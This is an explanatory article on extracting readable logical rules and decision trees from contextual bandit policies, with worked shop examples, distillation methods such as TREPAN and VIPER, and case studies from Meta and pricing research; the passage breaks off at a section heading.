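# Extracting interpretable decision rules from contextual bandit policies

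## Contextual bandits, their policies and logical rules

A contextual bandit is a program that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision for different cases and learns from the results. An online shop might use one to pick an offer for each visitor, and a health app might use one to pick a message for each patient. The facts the program has about a case before deciding are called the context, written x. The program picks one of a fixed list of actions, called arms, and then receives a number, the reward, which measures how well that action worked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The technique is common in industry. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the documented users of one recent algorithm.

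The program learns a policy, which maps contexts to arms or to probabilities over arms. The policy is usually stored as a list of coefficients or the weights of a neural network, which few people can read. Logical rules can express the same policy in a form that more people understand. A shop manager can check a rule such as "Offer B to new customers, and to anyone on a phone at the weekend", dispute it or type it into another system. Whether such a rule can replace the bandit depends on what the bandit does from one decision to the next.

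### The bandit loop

In each round t, a contextual bandit receives a context x_t, picks an arm a_t, observes a reward r_t for that arm only, and updates its estimates before the next round. If a visitor saw offer A and left, the log doesn't show how the visitor would have responded to offer B. Foster and Rakhlin call this partial feedback. Ordinary supervised learning is easier in this respect because every training example includes the correct answer. Full reinforcement learning is harder because each action also affects which situation comes next, whereas a contextual bandit treats the sequence of contexts as given.

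The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. Write f(x, a) for the true average reward of arm a in context x, and a*(x) for the arm with the highest average there. Then

Regret = Σ_t [ f(x_t, a*(x_t)) − f(x_t, a_t) ].

Regret is measured against the best arm for each context, a stricter standard than the best single arm for all contexts. Nobody can compute it in a live system, because f is unknown. Researchers use regret in proofs and in simulations where they have set f.

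A bandit combines a base learner, or reward model, which estimates f(x, a) from the data so far, with an exploration algorithm, which uses those estimates to choose an arm. Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues (2017) sort the algorithms in the literature by these two parts in *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees*. Linear and logistic regression are the standard reward models, according to the literature review *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025); decision trees and neural networks are also used.

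The reward model is there because contexts seldom repeat. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion possible contexts, and most would never come up twice, so a separate bandit for each context would have too little data to learn from. A model uses experience with one customer to estimate rewards for similar ones.

Bandit policies need to explore because a greedy policy, which always takes the arm with the highest estimated reward, can get stuck on a worse arm. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms and no contexts. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner tries each arm once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial. The learner then estimates that arm's reward as 0 and never tries it again, losing 1/4 on average in every later round.

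Three remedies dominate the literature.

An *epsilon-greedy* bandit takes the greedy arm with probability 1 − ε and picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε. With K arms, the greedy arm therefore has a total probability of 1 − ε(K − 1)/K and every other arm has ε/K. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses this form. For two arms and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The method is simple but somewhat wasteful, because it keeps trying arms that are plainly bad.

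*Upper confidence bound (UCB)* policies add a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward and choose the arm with the highest total. In the version without contexts, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so an arm tried once has ten times the margin of an arm tried 100 times. LinUCB, the version for linear reward models, uses a wide margin when the current context and arm are unlike those in the data. UCB is deterministic, so the same history and context always give the same arm, though not necessarily the greedy one.

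In *Thompson sampling*, the bandit keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of its reward model. In each round it draws one set of parameters at random, takes the arm that would be best if those parameters were correct, and updates the distribution with the reward. Decision trees have no natural distribution of this kind, so Elmachtoub and colleagues refit each arm's tree to a random resample of that arm's data and use the refitted tree as the draw.

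The choice of exploration strategy affects how fast a bandit learns. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Without contexts, the upper bound on regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy and as √T for UCB, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000 respectively.

### An example with eight contexts

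Take a shop with two offers, A and B, and a reward of 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. The bandit has three yes-or-no features: n (the customer is new), m (the customer is on a mobile phone) and w (it is the weekend). That makes eight contexts, and all eight are equally likely. After some weeks the bandit's linear reward model puts B's advantage over A, in probability of a purchase, at

0.10n + 0.06m + 0.04w − 0.09.

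| n | m | w | B's estimated advantage | Greedy arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.01 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.05 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.07 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.11 | B |

B is the better choice when the features contribute more than 0.09. Being new contributes 0.10, which is enough by itself. Being on a phone (0.06) or visiting on a weekend (0.04) is not enough alone, but together they also contribute 0.10. The greedy policy is therefore "offer B if the customer is new, or if the customer is on a phone and it is the weekend", in symbols n ∨ (m ∧ w). This rule replaces four coefficients and matches the policy in all eight contexts, but it omits the size of B's advantage, so the result is "B" whether the advantage is one percentage point or eleven.

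### Literals, clauses, lists and trees

A literal is a yes-or-no condition on one feature, or its negation, such as m or ¬m. A clause joins literals with AND, written ∧. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins clauses with OR, written ∨, and is true when at least one clause is true. The shop's greedy policy is a DNF whose two clauses are m ∧ w and the single literal n.

Logicians more often use "clause" for literals joined by OR, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls literals joined by AND a "term". Tsetlin machines are a family of learning systems that build their predictions from literals joined by AND, and researchers who work on them call each such formula a "clause", as in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025). This second sense is convenient for policies because anyone can check a case against an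 AND clause one literal at a time.

Each feature can appear plain, appear negated or be absent from a clause, so d features allow 3^d possible clauses. Three features allow 27 clauses and twenty allow about 3.5 billion, which is why no method for finding rules tries them all.

A decision list is a chain of if-then-else rules with a default at the end. The shop's policy can be written as "if n, offer B; else if m ∧ w, offer B; else offer A". Any DNF can be written as a decision list in which every rule has the same output and the default has the opposite one (*Decision list compression by mild random restrictions*, 2019). The same policy also fits a list with one literal per rule: "if n, offer B; else if ¬m, offer A; else if ¬w, offer A; else offer B". The order of these rules matters because "if ¬m, offer A" is wrong for a new customer at a desktop computer, and the list is correct only because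 its first rule already covers new customers. A reader who reads one rule in isolation can easily misread the policy.

A decision tree tests one feature at its root, and the answer determines which feature comes next, until the case reaches a leaf with an arm on it. A tree for the shop tests n first. A yes leads straight to B. A no leads to a test of m, where a no gives A and a yes leads to a test of w, which settles the matter. The four paths from root to leaf are

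- n, which ends at B
- ¬n ∧ ¬m, which ends at A
- ¬n ∧ m ∧ ¬w, which ends at A
- ¬n ∧ m ∧ w, which ends at B.

Each path is a clause, because a case reaches a leaf only by passing every test on the way. Joining the clauses that end at B with ∨ gives n ∨ (¬n ∧ m ∧ w). The ¬n is redundant because new customers get B anyway, and removing it gives n ∨ (m ∧ w) again.

So a tree always yields a DNF with no more clauses than the tree has leaves. The converse fails, as Servedio notes. The shop's DNF has two clauses, but a tree with two leaves can test only one feature, so it can't represent the same rule. A DNF can also contain more than one reason for a decision. Each customer follows exactly one path through a tree, because the paths never overlap, whereas a new customer on a phone at the weekend satisfies both clauses of the DNF and so has two reasons for the same offer.

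Trees and lists also work with more than two arms, because a leaf or a rule can specify any arm. A DNF outputs only yes or no, so three offers need a formula each, and some customers may then satisfy several formulas or none. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) resolves conflicts between rules by weighting each rule by counts of the cases it covers, but some situations still match no rule because they were rare or absent in the data.

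### Turning numbers into conditions

The shop's three features are already yes-or-no, but most real features are numbers, which a clause cannot contain. Binarisation replaces each number with yes-or-no conditions of the form "at least this threshold".

Suppose the shop also records d, the number of days since the customer opened an account, and picks the thresholds 30 and 365. The number d becomes two conditions, d ≥ 30 and d ≥ 365. A 12-day-old account meets neither condition, a 45-day-old account meets only the first, and a 900-day-old account meets both. A 300-day-old account also meets only the first, because the conditions don't distinguish between values of d that are on the same side of both thresholds.

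Now suppose the bandit uses the raw number of days and switches from B to A at day 90. No formula over the two conditions can express this switch, because any such formula gives all accounts between 30 and 364 days the same arm and is therefore wrong on one side of day 90. *CRISP* (2026), a framework for learning with clauses, makes the general point that the encoding determines which information survives and which clauses a learner can form.

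The format of the conditions also affects how long a rule is. *Spectral Haar Binarizer* (2026) contrasts ordered threshold conditions, known as thermometer encoding, with conditions that each pick out one interval. "Between 30 and 364 days" takes two literals under thermometer encoding, d ≥ 30 and ¬(d ≥ 365), but only one under interval encoding. With ten intervals, however, "at least the sixth threshold" is a single literal under thermometer encoding, while interval encoding needs a clause that excludes six intervals one by one.

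In principle, every value in the data can serve as a threshold without losing information, as *MLIC* (2018) observes, though its own experiments used ten thresholds per feature, placed at quantiles. Other work uses as few as three. Quantiles tend to produce cut-offs like "age > 36.33", which *BoolXLLM* (2026) gives as an example of an arbitrary split. It instead has a language model propose thresholds that are meaningful to people, such as 35.

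Published results differ on how much binarising continuous features beforehand harms a decision tree. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) compares the best trees of depth three with and without prior binarisation. On the Bean dataset, accuracy was 86.8% with all thresholds and 84.6% with ten per feature; on Bidding, it was 99.3% either way. Writing out all the thresholds for Bean would take 211,343 conditions instead of 160. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) found almost no difference in loss between using all thresholds and using a small set guessed by an earlier method, on samples of 2,000 cases from four datasets. However, the same guessing method reached only 79.9% accuracy on Bean. A few thresholds are therefore often enough, but this needs checking on each dataset. Both comparisons also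 concern trees that predict labels. In rules that describe a bandit, the thresholds that matter are the points where the bandit changes arm, and these need not be quantiles of the feature values.

### What the rules describe

"The bandit's rules" can mean rules for three different objects.

One is the greedy policy at a single moment, which freezes the reward model and chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward in each context. The formula n ∨ (m ∧ w) is of this kind. Most rule-extraction methods try to imitate such a frozen policy, called the teacher policy. The extracted rules are a surrogate, and their fidelity is the share of contexts in which they choose the same arm as the teacher.

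Another is the set of probabilities over arms. A live bandit explores, so the arm a customer sees is not always the one with the highest estimate, a point that Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, list among the obstacles to interpreting these systems. Under epsilon-greedy the repair is easy: keep the formula and attach 95% and 5% to it. Other exploration methods make the probabilities depend on how close the estimates are. Foster and Rakhlin recommend inverse gap weighting, which gives arm a the probability

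p(a) = 1 / (λ + 2γ · gap(a)),

where gap(a) is the distance between the estimate for a and the best estimate, γ sets how strongly the bandit favours the best arm, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 50, a new customer at a desktop on a weekday, where B leads by 0.01, sees B with a probability of about 62%. A new customer on a phone at the weekend, where B leads by 0.11, sees it with a probability of about 92%. The greedy rule is identical for these two people. Rules for the probabilities would have to keep them apart.

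The remaining object is the learning process, or how each reward changes the estimates and, through them, later choices. A formula over n, m and w cannot describe this process, because it always gives the same arm for the same context, whereas a bandit that is still learning can change its choice. LinUCB's choice, for instance, depends on a vector of coefficients and on a matrix built from every past context and arm. There is less need for extraction here, because the learning procedure is a short algorithm that somebody wrote and can share, and only what it has produced after a million customers is unreadable.

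### Why people want rules

The most immediate use of extracted rules is to check a policy. *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built by engineers at Meta that extracts readable segments from complex personalisation models. The models came from randomised experiments rather than bandits, but they present the same problem of an unreadable policy. One product team used the segments to review a model that chose login screens. They found that people with a recent password failure responded best to one particular screen, which is plausible. They also discovered that they had been recording one feature's values incorrectly, an error that a score for average performance could easily have missed. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) goes further by mining rules from a trained game-playing agent to both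 test and improve it. One rule has the agent go north if there is a pellet to the north, a certain ghost to the west, and no wall to the north or west.

Explaining a policy is a different task with a different audience, because the people who run bandits are often marketers or product managers. Maher and colleagues showed a dashboard of bandit statistics to three marketing professionals. All three could tell that the bandit was beating the default offer, but none could define the column that gave each arm's contribution, even after prompting. Wu and colleagues interviewed six people from product teams and found that those with less experience of data analysis preferred a flat chart of segments to a small tree, because they could not read the tree immediately. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a logically simple format may not be easy to read.

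Replacing the policy is the most demanding use of the rules, because they then make the decisions themselves. Complex models are hard to maintain, and at Meta a few if-else statements replaced the call to the model in several products. One such set of rules, for page layout, achieved more than 80% of the organisation's goal on its target metric. A replacement can get good results without making identical decisions. Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, trained decision trees and random forests to imitate larger models that select people for health interventions. Every imitation came within 0.011 of the model it imitated in estimated utility on the observational data. But the overlap in the people they selected, measured as the number both chose divided by the number either chose,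 ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. That may be enough for a replacement, but an auditor who wants to know why the original model passed over a particular patient needs closer agreement.

Rules that replace a model also do not learn from new data. Wu and colleagues report that the complex models, though they require upkeep, can adapt to a changing user base through retraining, while the if-else statements may become outdated unless someone regenerates them.

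## Copying a trained policy into a decision tree

The most common way to extract rules from a frozen bandit policy is to train a decision tree to imitate it. An analyst runs the policy on many contexts, records the arm it selects for each, and fits the tree to predict the arm from the context. The method needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it works for linear models, neural networks and ensembles of trees.

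Copying a trained policy into a decision tree comes from 1990s research on neural networks. Earlier tools searched for rules that matched a network's behavior. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network on any input. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* then introduced TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from the network's outputs. On four datasets, trees with at most 15 branching points agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also 1 to 11 percentage points more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard tree learner, built directly from the data.

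### Choosing contexts and asking for arms

The shop has only eight contexts, so an analyst can query the bandit on all of them. With thirty features there are too many contexts to query, and the analyst needs a sample. Logged contexts are a natural starting point because they come from real customers. But each split divides the sample, and after ten even splits a log of 100,000 contexts leaves about 100 at each branch. TREPAN adds to the sample by generating contexts that satisfy all the tests on the path to a branch and running the network on them. In its published tests, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

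Invented contexts can be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it could produce a "new" customer with a 900-day-old account. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, measured the effect of the choice of sample across six classification tasks. Drawing inputs uniformly from all possible inputs lowered fidelity considerably in three of them. Using only the real training cases also lowered it in three. In a telephone task, though, the real cases alone gave clearly better trees, because the features depended on each other in ways that the invented cases ignored. In the task with the largest training sets, invented cases made little difference. A bandit with heavy traffic has a long log and correlated features, so it is usually safer to use logged contexts and add invented ones only in branches that few logged contexts reach.

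The next step is to compute the teacher's greedy arm in each sampled context. The logged arms are a poor substitute because an epsilon-greedy bandit with two arms and ε = 0.1 picks the non-greedy arm 5% of the time, and the older entries come from earlier versions of the policy.

A tree learner then finds the yes-or-no test that best separates the contexts by arm, splits the sample on it, and repeats this in each part. TREPAN chooses which branch to split next by multiplying the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases it gets wrong. A branch reached by 40% of customers and wrong for 10% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before one reached by 5% and wrong for 50%, which scores 0.025. The analyst can therefore stop at any size and still have the most useful splits.

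### Weighting a mistake by its cost

Fitting a tree to arms alone counts all disagreements equally. In the shop, offering A to a new customer on a phone at the weekend lowers the purchase probability by 0.11, while offering it to a new customer at a desktop on a weekday lowers it by only 0.01. A tree that makes the first mistake once is worse than one that makes two mistakes as small as the second.

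Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in VIPER, an algorithm for copying neural networks that play games or control machines. It uses two quantities that such a network often supplies. Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the total from following the teacher throughout. If a tree π takes action π(s) in situation s, its loss there is

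ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

Tree learners can't easily minimise this directly, so VIPER charges every disagreement the price of the worst available action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

For a bandit both expressions become simpler. The decision is over after one reward, so there is nothing later to add and Q(x, a) is just the reward model's estimate, written f̂(x, a). A greedy teacher takes the arm with the highest estimate, so V(x) = max_a f̂(x, a). Substituting gives

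ℓ(x, π) = max_a f̂(x, a) − f̂(x, π(x))

weight(x) = max_a f̂(x, a) − min_a f̂(x, a).

The weighted error of a tree is the sum of weight(x) over the contexts where the tree and the teacher choose different arms. With two arms, a tree that disagrees with the teacher must choose the arm with the lowest estimate. If the bandit's estimates are right, each disagreement therefore loses exactly weight(x) in reward, and the weighted error equals the total reward lost.

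With three or more arms, VIPER's weighted error is only an upper bound on the estimated reward lost. Suppose the estimated rewards for offers A, B and C are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10. A tree that picks B loses 0.01, but its weighted error is 0.20, the same as for picking C. This can lead to the wrong tree. Suppose a second context has estimates of 0.10, 0.29 and 0.30, and the tree is so small that both contexts must share a leaf. The teacher picks A in the first context and C in the second. Assigning A to the leaf gives a total weighted error of 0.20, while assigning B gives 0.40 because B differs from the teacher's choice in both contexts. But B earns the most reward, losing 0.02 in total where A and C each lose 0.20.

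VIPER applies the weights by resampling training examples with probability proportional to weight, then fits a tree to the sample with CART, an ordinary tree learner. The shop's eight weights add up to 0.42, so the context with weight 0.11 makes up about 26% of the draws and each context with weight 0.01 about 2.4%. In a sample of 100 draws, the customer who isn't new, is on a phone and visits at the weekend has a 9% chance of never appearing. Without that example, nothing in the sample leads CART to learn m ∧ w. An analyst who wants an exact copy should use a large sample or leave the weights out.

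When a teacher stores only probabilities over actions, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. This is risky for a bandit. Under epsilon-greedy, the two probabilities are 95% and 5% in every context, so every weight is the same and carries no information. Inverse gap weighting does better because its probabilities depend on the gap between the estimates. With the formula and settings used earlier (2γ = 100, and λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one), the two arms have probabilities of about 61.8% and 38.2% at a gap of 0.01, and about 91.7% and 8.3% at a gap of 0.11. The weights are then ln(0.618/0.382) ≈ 0.48 and ln(0.917/0.083) ≈ 2.40, so the larger gap at least gets the larger weight.

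Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER's trees were ten times smaller than those of DAgger, the unweighted method it extends, and that trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly from a symbolic description of the screen. VIPER repeatedly collects new examples while the tree plays, because a tree's mistakes in a game lead to situations that the teacher seldom meets. In a bandit, one round of sampling is enough, because the contexts don't depend on which arms were chosen.

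### Growing the shop's tree

The smallest useful tree has one test. These are the three candidates, each with the better arm on either side:

| Test | Resulting rule | Contexts wrong, out of 8 | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | B for new customers, A for others | 1 | 0.01 |
| m | B on a phone, A otherwise | 3 | 0.09 |
| w | B at the weekend, A otherwise | 3 | 0.13 |

Testing m and testing w lead to the same number of mistakes, but the weights favor m because the mistakes from testing w lose more value. The test on n is best with or without the weights. It has a fidelity of 7/8 and, with all eight contexts equally likely, a value loss of 0.01/8 = 0.00125 per decision, or one purchase in 800 visits.

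The remaining mistake is the returning customer on a phone at the weekend, who should see B. No single further test reduces the error. Among customers who aren't new, splitting on m groups this context with the phone user on a weekday, where A leads by 0.03, so the leaf still chooses A. Splitting on w has the same result. A learner that splits only when the error falls immediately therefore stops at "B for new customers". CART scores a split by how mixed the two resulting groups are, so separating off a group that is purely A improves the score, and CART splits on m. A further test on w corrects the remaining mistake, and the tree then matches the teacher in all eight contexts.

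In the tree from the earlier example, the paths to B are n and ¬n ∧ m ∧ w. A general way to find redundant literals such as ¬n is to delete one literal, find the contexts that the shorter clause newly covers, and check which arm the teacher chooses in them.

- Deleting ¬n adds new customers on a phone at the weekend. The teacher gives them B, so the literal can go.
- Deleting m adds returning desktop customers at the weekend. The teacher gives them A, so m stays.
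- Deleting w adds returning phone customers on weekdays. They also get A, so w stays.

The clause shrinks to m ∧ w, as before. The same procedure shortens the rule for A. Its path ¬n ∧ m ∧ ¬w becomes ¬n ∧ ¬w, because returning desktop customers on weekdays also get A.

With many features, the analyst can check only a sample of the newly covered contexts, and a literal that looks redundant may matter for a rare kind of customer. Once literals are dropped, clauses for different arms can overlap, so somebody has to decide which one comes first. TREPAN's trees can also expand into many clauses, because each test can require at least m of n conditions. A test that requires at least five of ten conditions fits on one line of a tree but expands into 252 clauses.

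A tree that copies a policy exactly is often too big to read, so the analyst has to choose how large a tree to use. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit a surrogate tree to an agent and aims for a tree that is both faithful and readable, two goals that conflict as the tree grows. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures this conflict by converting a neural policy into a large tree, pruning it step by step, and recording the reward after every cut.

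### Where small trees go wrong

Craven's thesis includes an early test on a system that, like a bandit, learned from rewards. The teacher was a neural network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. It used 31 features, such as which buttons people had pressed and how long ago, to decide whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue. A tree with only four branching points chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Craven then plotted the network's Q values for the two actions. The tree's disagreements clustered tightly where the values were almost equal, and it nearly always matched the network when one action was clearly better. Most of its mistakes were therefore minor, even though TREPAN did not weight mistakes by how serious they were.

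In another experiment, a network predicted whether the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark would rise or fall the next day. The tree's fidelity was only about 80% and hardly improved with size, but trading on its predictions produced a profit curve close to the network's. Craven suggests adding a third label, "either", for cases in which the teacher has no strong preference. In the shop, labelling the two contexts with a gap of 0.01 as "either" leaves six contexts, and the single test on n gets all six right. The shorter rule isn't misleading as long as readers know that the teacher had no strong preference in some contexts.

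### Meta's system

The Meta system that Wu and colleagues describe relies on tree distillation. Its teacher is a treatment-effect model fitted to randomised experiments. Engineers assign people at random to several versions of a product, and the model estimates how each version would change each person's outcomes. Unlike a running bandit, the model does not explore and changes only when somebody retrains it. But its estimates play the same role as f̂(x, a), so the tree methods also apply to a frozen bandit. The "HTE" in the methods' names stands for heterogeneous treatment effects, meaning effects that differ between people.

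**Distill-HTE** copies the estimated effects instead of the chosen treatment. For each treatment, it fits one tree that predicts the effects on several outcomes at once, such as engagement and loading time, by minimising the squared distance from the teacher's estimates. Each leaf is a segment of people with a confidence interval around its effect. The system removes leaves with too few people from either the treatment or control group, and it chooses the splits on one dataset and estimates the effects on another. Because the segments can differ from one treatment's tree to another's, Meta uses this method for explanation and has others for making decisions.

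**Distill-Policy** is the basic method. It labels each person with the treatment that has the highest predicted outcome, fits a classification tree to those labels, and assigns everyone in a leaf the most common treatment there. It counts all labeling mistakes equally when fitting the tree.

**GreedyTreeSearch-HTE** uses predicted outcomes instead of labels. For a group of people S, let M(S) be the highest total predicted outcome from giving everyone in S the same treatment. The algorithm splits S only if M(left group) + M(right group) > M(S). It would assign B to the shared leaf, which avoids the three-arm problem described above. But in the shop example, it stops after the test on n because no single further test raises the total. The engineers chose a greedy search for speed; an exact search took 2.5 hours on 100,000 people.

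**Guidance trees** use only stored data to join two finished policies with one or two extra splits, so that some people follow one policy and the rest follow the other. One version tries every split and every pair of policies, and keeps the combination with the highest off-policy estimate of reward. Another treats the policies as arms and assigns one at random to each person in the dataset. If the policy's treatment matches what the person received, this version uses the recorded outcome; otherwise, it uses the model's prediction. It then fits a greedy tree to the results.

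Wu and colleagues compared the methods on three public datasets. IHDP comes from a study of home visits and infants' cognitive development. Synthetic A is simulated. Email Marketing covers 64,000 customers in a real experiment with three treatments, and its unobserved outcomes are filled in from similar customers. Each dataset therefore has an outcome for every treatment, so regret can be computed. The table gives regret relative to the black-box policy, so lower is better. "No-HTE" trees learn from the recorded outcomes without a teacher.

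| Policy | IHDP | Synthetic A | Email Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (teacher) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best single treatment for everyone | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.04 |
| Distill-Policy | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| GreedyTreeSearch-HTE | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Guidance trees | 0.96–1.11 | 0.01–0.02 | 1.04 |
| No-HTE | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.05–1.30 |

The best method depends on the dataset. In IHDP, most people benefit from the treatment, so giving it to everyone works better than every personalised policy. In Synthetic A, people differ sharply, and the copied trees perform far better than their teacher. In Email Marketing, the teacher performs slightly better than the trees, which do only as well as sending everyone the same email.

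Trees built from the same data can also recommend different treatments, so reading one as an explanation of another can be misleading. On a dataset with real patient features from a COVID drug trial and simulated outcomes, Distill-HTE found the most negative effect among people who started the drug 4.5 to 10.5 days after their first symptoms and had two enzyme levels in the normal range. GreedyTreeSearch-HTE's policy gave the drug to everyone who started within 11 days, including those people.

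Meta used the system on two products in different ways. For the page layout mentioned earlier, rules replaced the model. One new layout raised the team's main metric but lowered a second metric that the team had promised to protect. The other layout did not change the second metric and helped only some groups. The extracted rules gave the first layout to people with a history of viewing the relevant media and the second to those who seldom viewed it. With the control group set at 100, Distill-Policy's estimated score on the main metric was 100.9, compared with 100.8 for giving everyone the first layout. The margins of error were 0.7, so the difference was too small to show which was better. The team tested two sets of rules on live users and launched one.

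For the login screens, Meta used Distill-HTE to explain the black-box policy rather than replace it. Besides the pattern for recent password failures, the tree showed that active app users responded best to a one-click login, while people who mainly used the website preferred the traditional screen. The team shipped the black-box policy after this review, and Meta now reruns Distill-HTE whenever it retrains one of these models. In other products, if-else statements replace the model, which also suits apps that have to start quickly.

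### A better reward is not a better copy

On Synthetic A, Distill-Policy had 0.05 of its teacher's regret. It can't be a faithful copy. Regret depends only on which treatment each person gets, so two policies that always agree have the same regret. Write D for the people to whom the tree and the teacher give different treatments, and Y_i(a) for person i's outcome under treatment a. Then

Regret(teacher) − Regret(tree) = Σ_{i in D} [ Y_i(tree's choice) − Y_i(teacher's choice) ].

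If D is empty, the right-hand side is zero. Here it equals 95% of the teacher's regret, so the tree must have chosen different actions from the teacher for some people, and those actions were better on balance. The figure doesn't show how many people are in D, since a few large improvements would produce the same total as many small ones.

A likely reason is that a small tree averages the teacher's estimates over everyone in a leaf, which cancels some of their noise. This averaging helps when the tree will replace the teacher, but it is a serious defect when the tree is used to audit the teacher, because it also removes the odd decisions about small groups that an auditor is looking for.

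Equal reward is no better as evidence that a tree makes the same choices as its teacher. In one of Acharva and Yener's experiments, the teacher ranked people with obesity by how much they would benefit from no longer having it, and a decision tree copied the ranking. Estimated utility was 0.7858 for the teacher and 0.7854 for the tree, but the overlap between the people they selected was only 0.75. If both used their full budget of 133 places, they agreed on 114 people and each chose 19 whom the other left out. The tree's rules are easy to read. One gives priority to women with at most three pregnancies and a score for family history of diabetes above 0.738, and its predicted benefit of 44.9 percentage points is close to the teacher's 45.7. Near the cut-off, however, the tree's ranking had almost no relation to the teacher's, and for the three other copies in the experiment the relation was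 slightly negative. As with Craven's lifts, the copies failed where the choice was close, but here those choices still determine whether a particular patient gets help.

The choice of teacher affects whether a new sample of data would produce similar rules. Huang, Tang and Kenney, in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), fit a flexible model and then fit a tree to its predictions, because trees grown directly on noisy experimental data change too much from sample to sample. They recommend choosing the teacher whose tree finds the most stable subgroups. The results from Meta also favour using a teacher. On the COVID data, the error in estimated effects was 0.20 for Distill-HTE and 1.46 for single trees fitted directly to the outcomes, on a scale where an earlier segment-finding method scores 1. The boosted-tree model scored 0.58, so here too the copy was more accurate than a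 black box of the kind it imitates.

### Distilling prices

In pricing, the tree that copies the teacher most closely may not earn the most revenue. Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020), in *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, consider a market where half the customers will pay up to 10 and the other half up to 12. A perfect teacher charges each group its maximum and earns an average of 11 per customer. If a regression tree may set only one price and is trained to imitate the teacher's prices, it sets their average, 11. It then loses the half who will pay only 10 and earns 5.5 per customer, whereas a price of 10 would keep everyone and earn 10.

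Their alternative, the student prescriptive tree, uses the teacher's predicted probability f̂(x, p) that customer x buys at price p, rather than the teacher's prices. Each leaf gets the single price p that maximizes total expected revenue, the sum of p · f̂(x, p) over its customers, and each split is chosen to raise this total the most. GreedyTreeSearch-HTE follows the same principle, with predicted outcomes in place of revenue.

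Biggs and colleagues also tried copying the teacher's demand predictions into a tree and then using the copy to choose prices. On a simulated dataset where the best possible revenue was 3.49 per customer, this earned 2.44 with a tree of depth three and 3.04 at depth ten. The prescriptive tree earned about 3.4 at depth three, roughly matching its teacher. Customers with similar demand don't necessarily have similar best prices, so the copied demand tree splits customers on the wrong distinctions. The prescriptive tree fell further short on a dataset with twenty features, where its average revenue was 2.14 and the best possible was 2.94, but the two other tree methods did worse.

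On data from a grocery chain, the method's prices were predicted to bring in 67% more revenue per customer than existing prices for strawberries and 22% more for milk. One of the strawberry rules sets a price of $1.99 for single men with incomes below $125,000. The predictions came from a second demand model, trained on the other half of the data, and no shop charged the new prices. The data lacked a price whenever a shopper didn't buy, so the researchers filled it in from recent sales, with an accuracy of 83% for strawberries and 77% for milk.

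Biggs and colleagues prove a bound on how much revenue a tree needs to lose. Part of the bound comes from the teacher's errors, which the tree inherits. The other part shrinks with the tree's depth k and grows with the number of features d, in proportion to 2^(−k/d) · √d. Halving this second part takes d extra levels, though they describe the decay as rapid. With six features, the tree would need six more levels and 64 times as many leaves, which is far more than anyone would read.

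In their work with a large international airline, the trees for first-class tickets had a depth of only three or four. Airlines have to file their pricing rules with a company that distributes fares, and this airline wanted to file only a few. The teacher used 65 features, while each route's tree used six, including how early the customer books, how many seats remain and whether the trip includes a Saturday night. The trees' predicted revenue was still well above that of the existing prices. But a tree limited to those six features, however deep, can't reproduce the teacher's decision when one of the other 59 changes the price in a way the six don't reflect.

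## Bandits that learn logical clauses directly

A copied tree can always differ from the policy it was copied from. One way to avoid this is to build a bandit whose own policy is a logical formula, which researchers have tried since 1990. The formula an analyst reads is the one that chooses the arm in the oldest version, but not in the best-known recent version, the Tsetlin machine bandit.

### Kaelbling's short clauses

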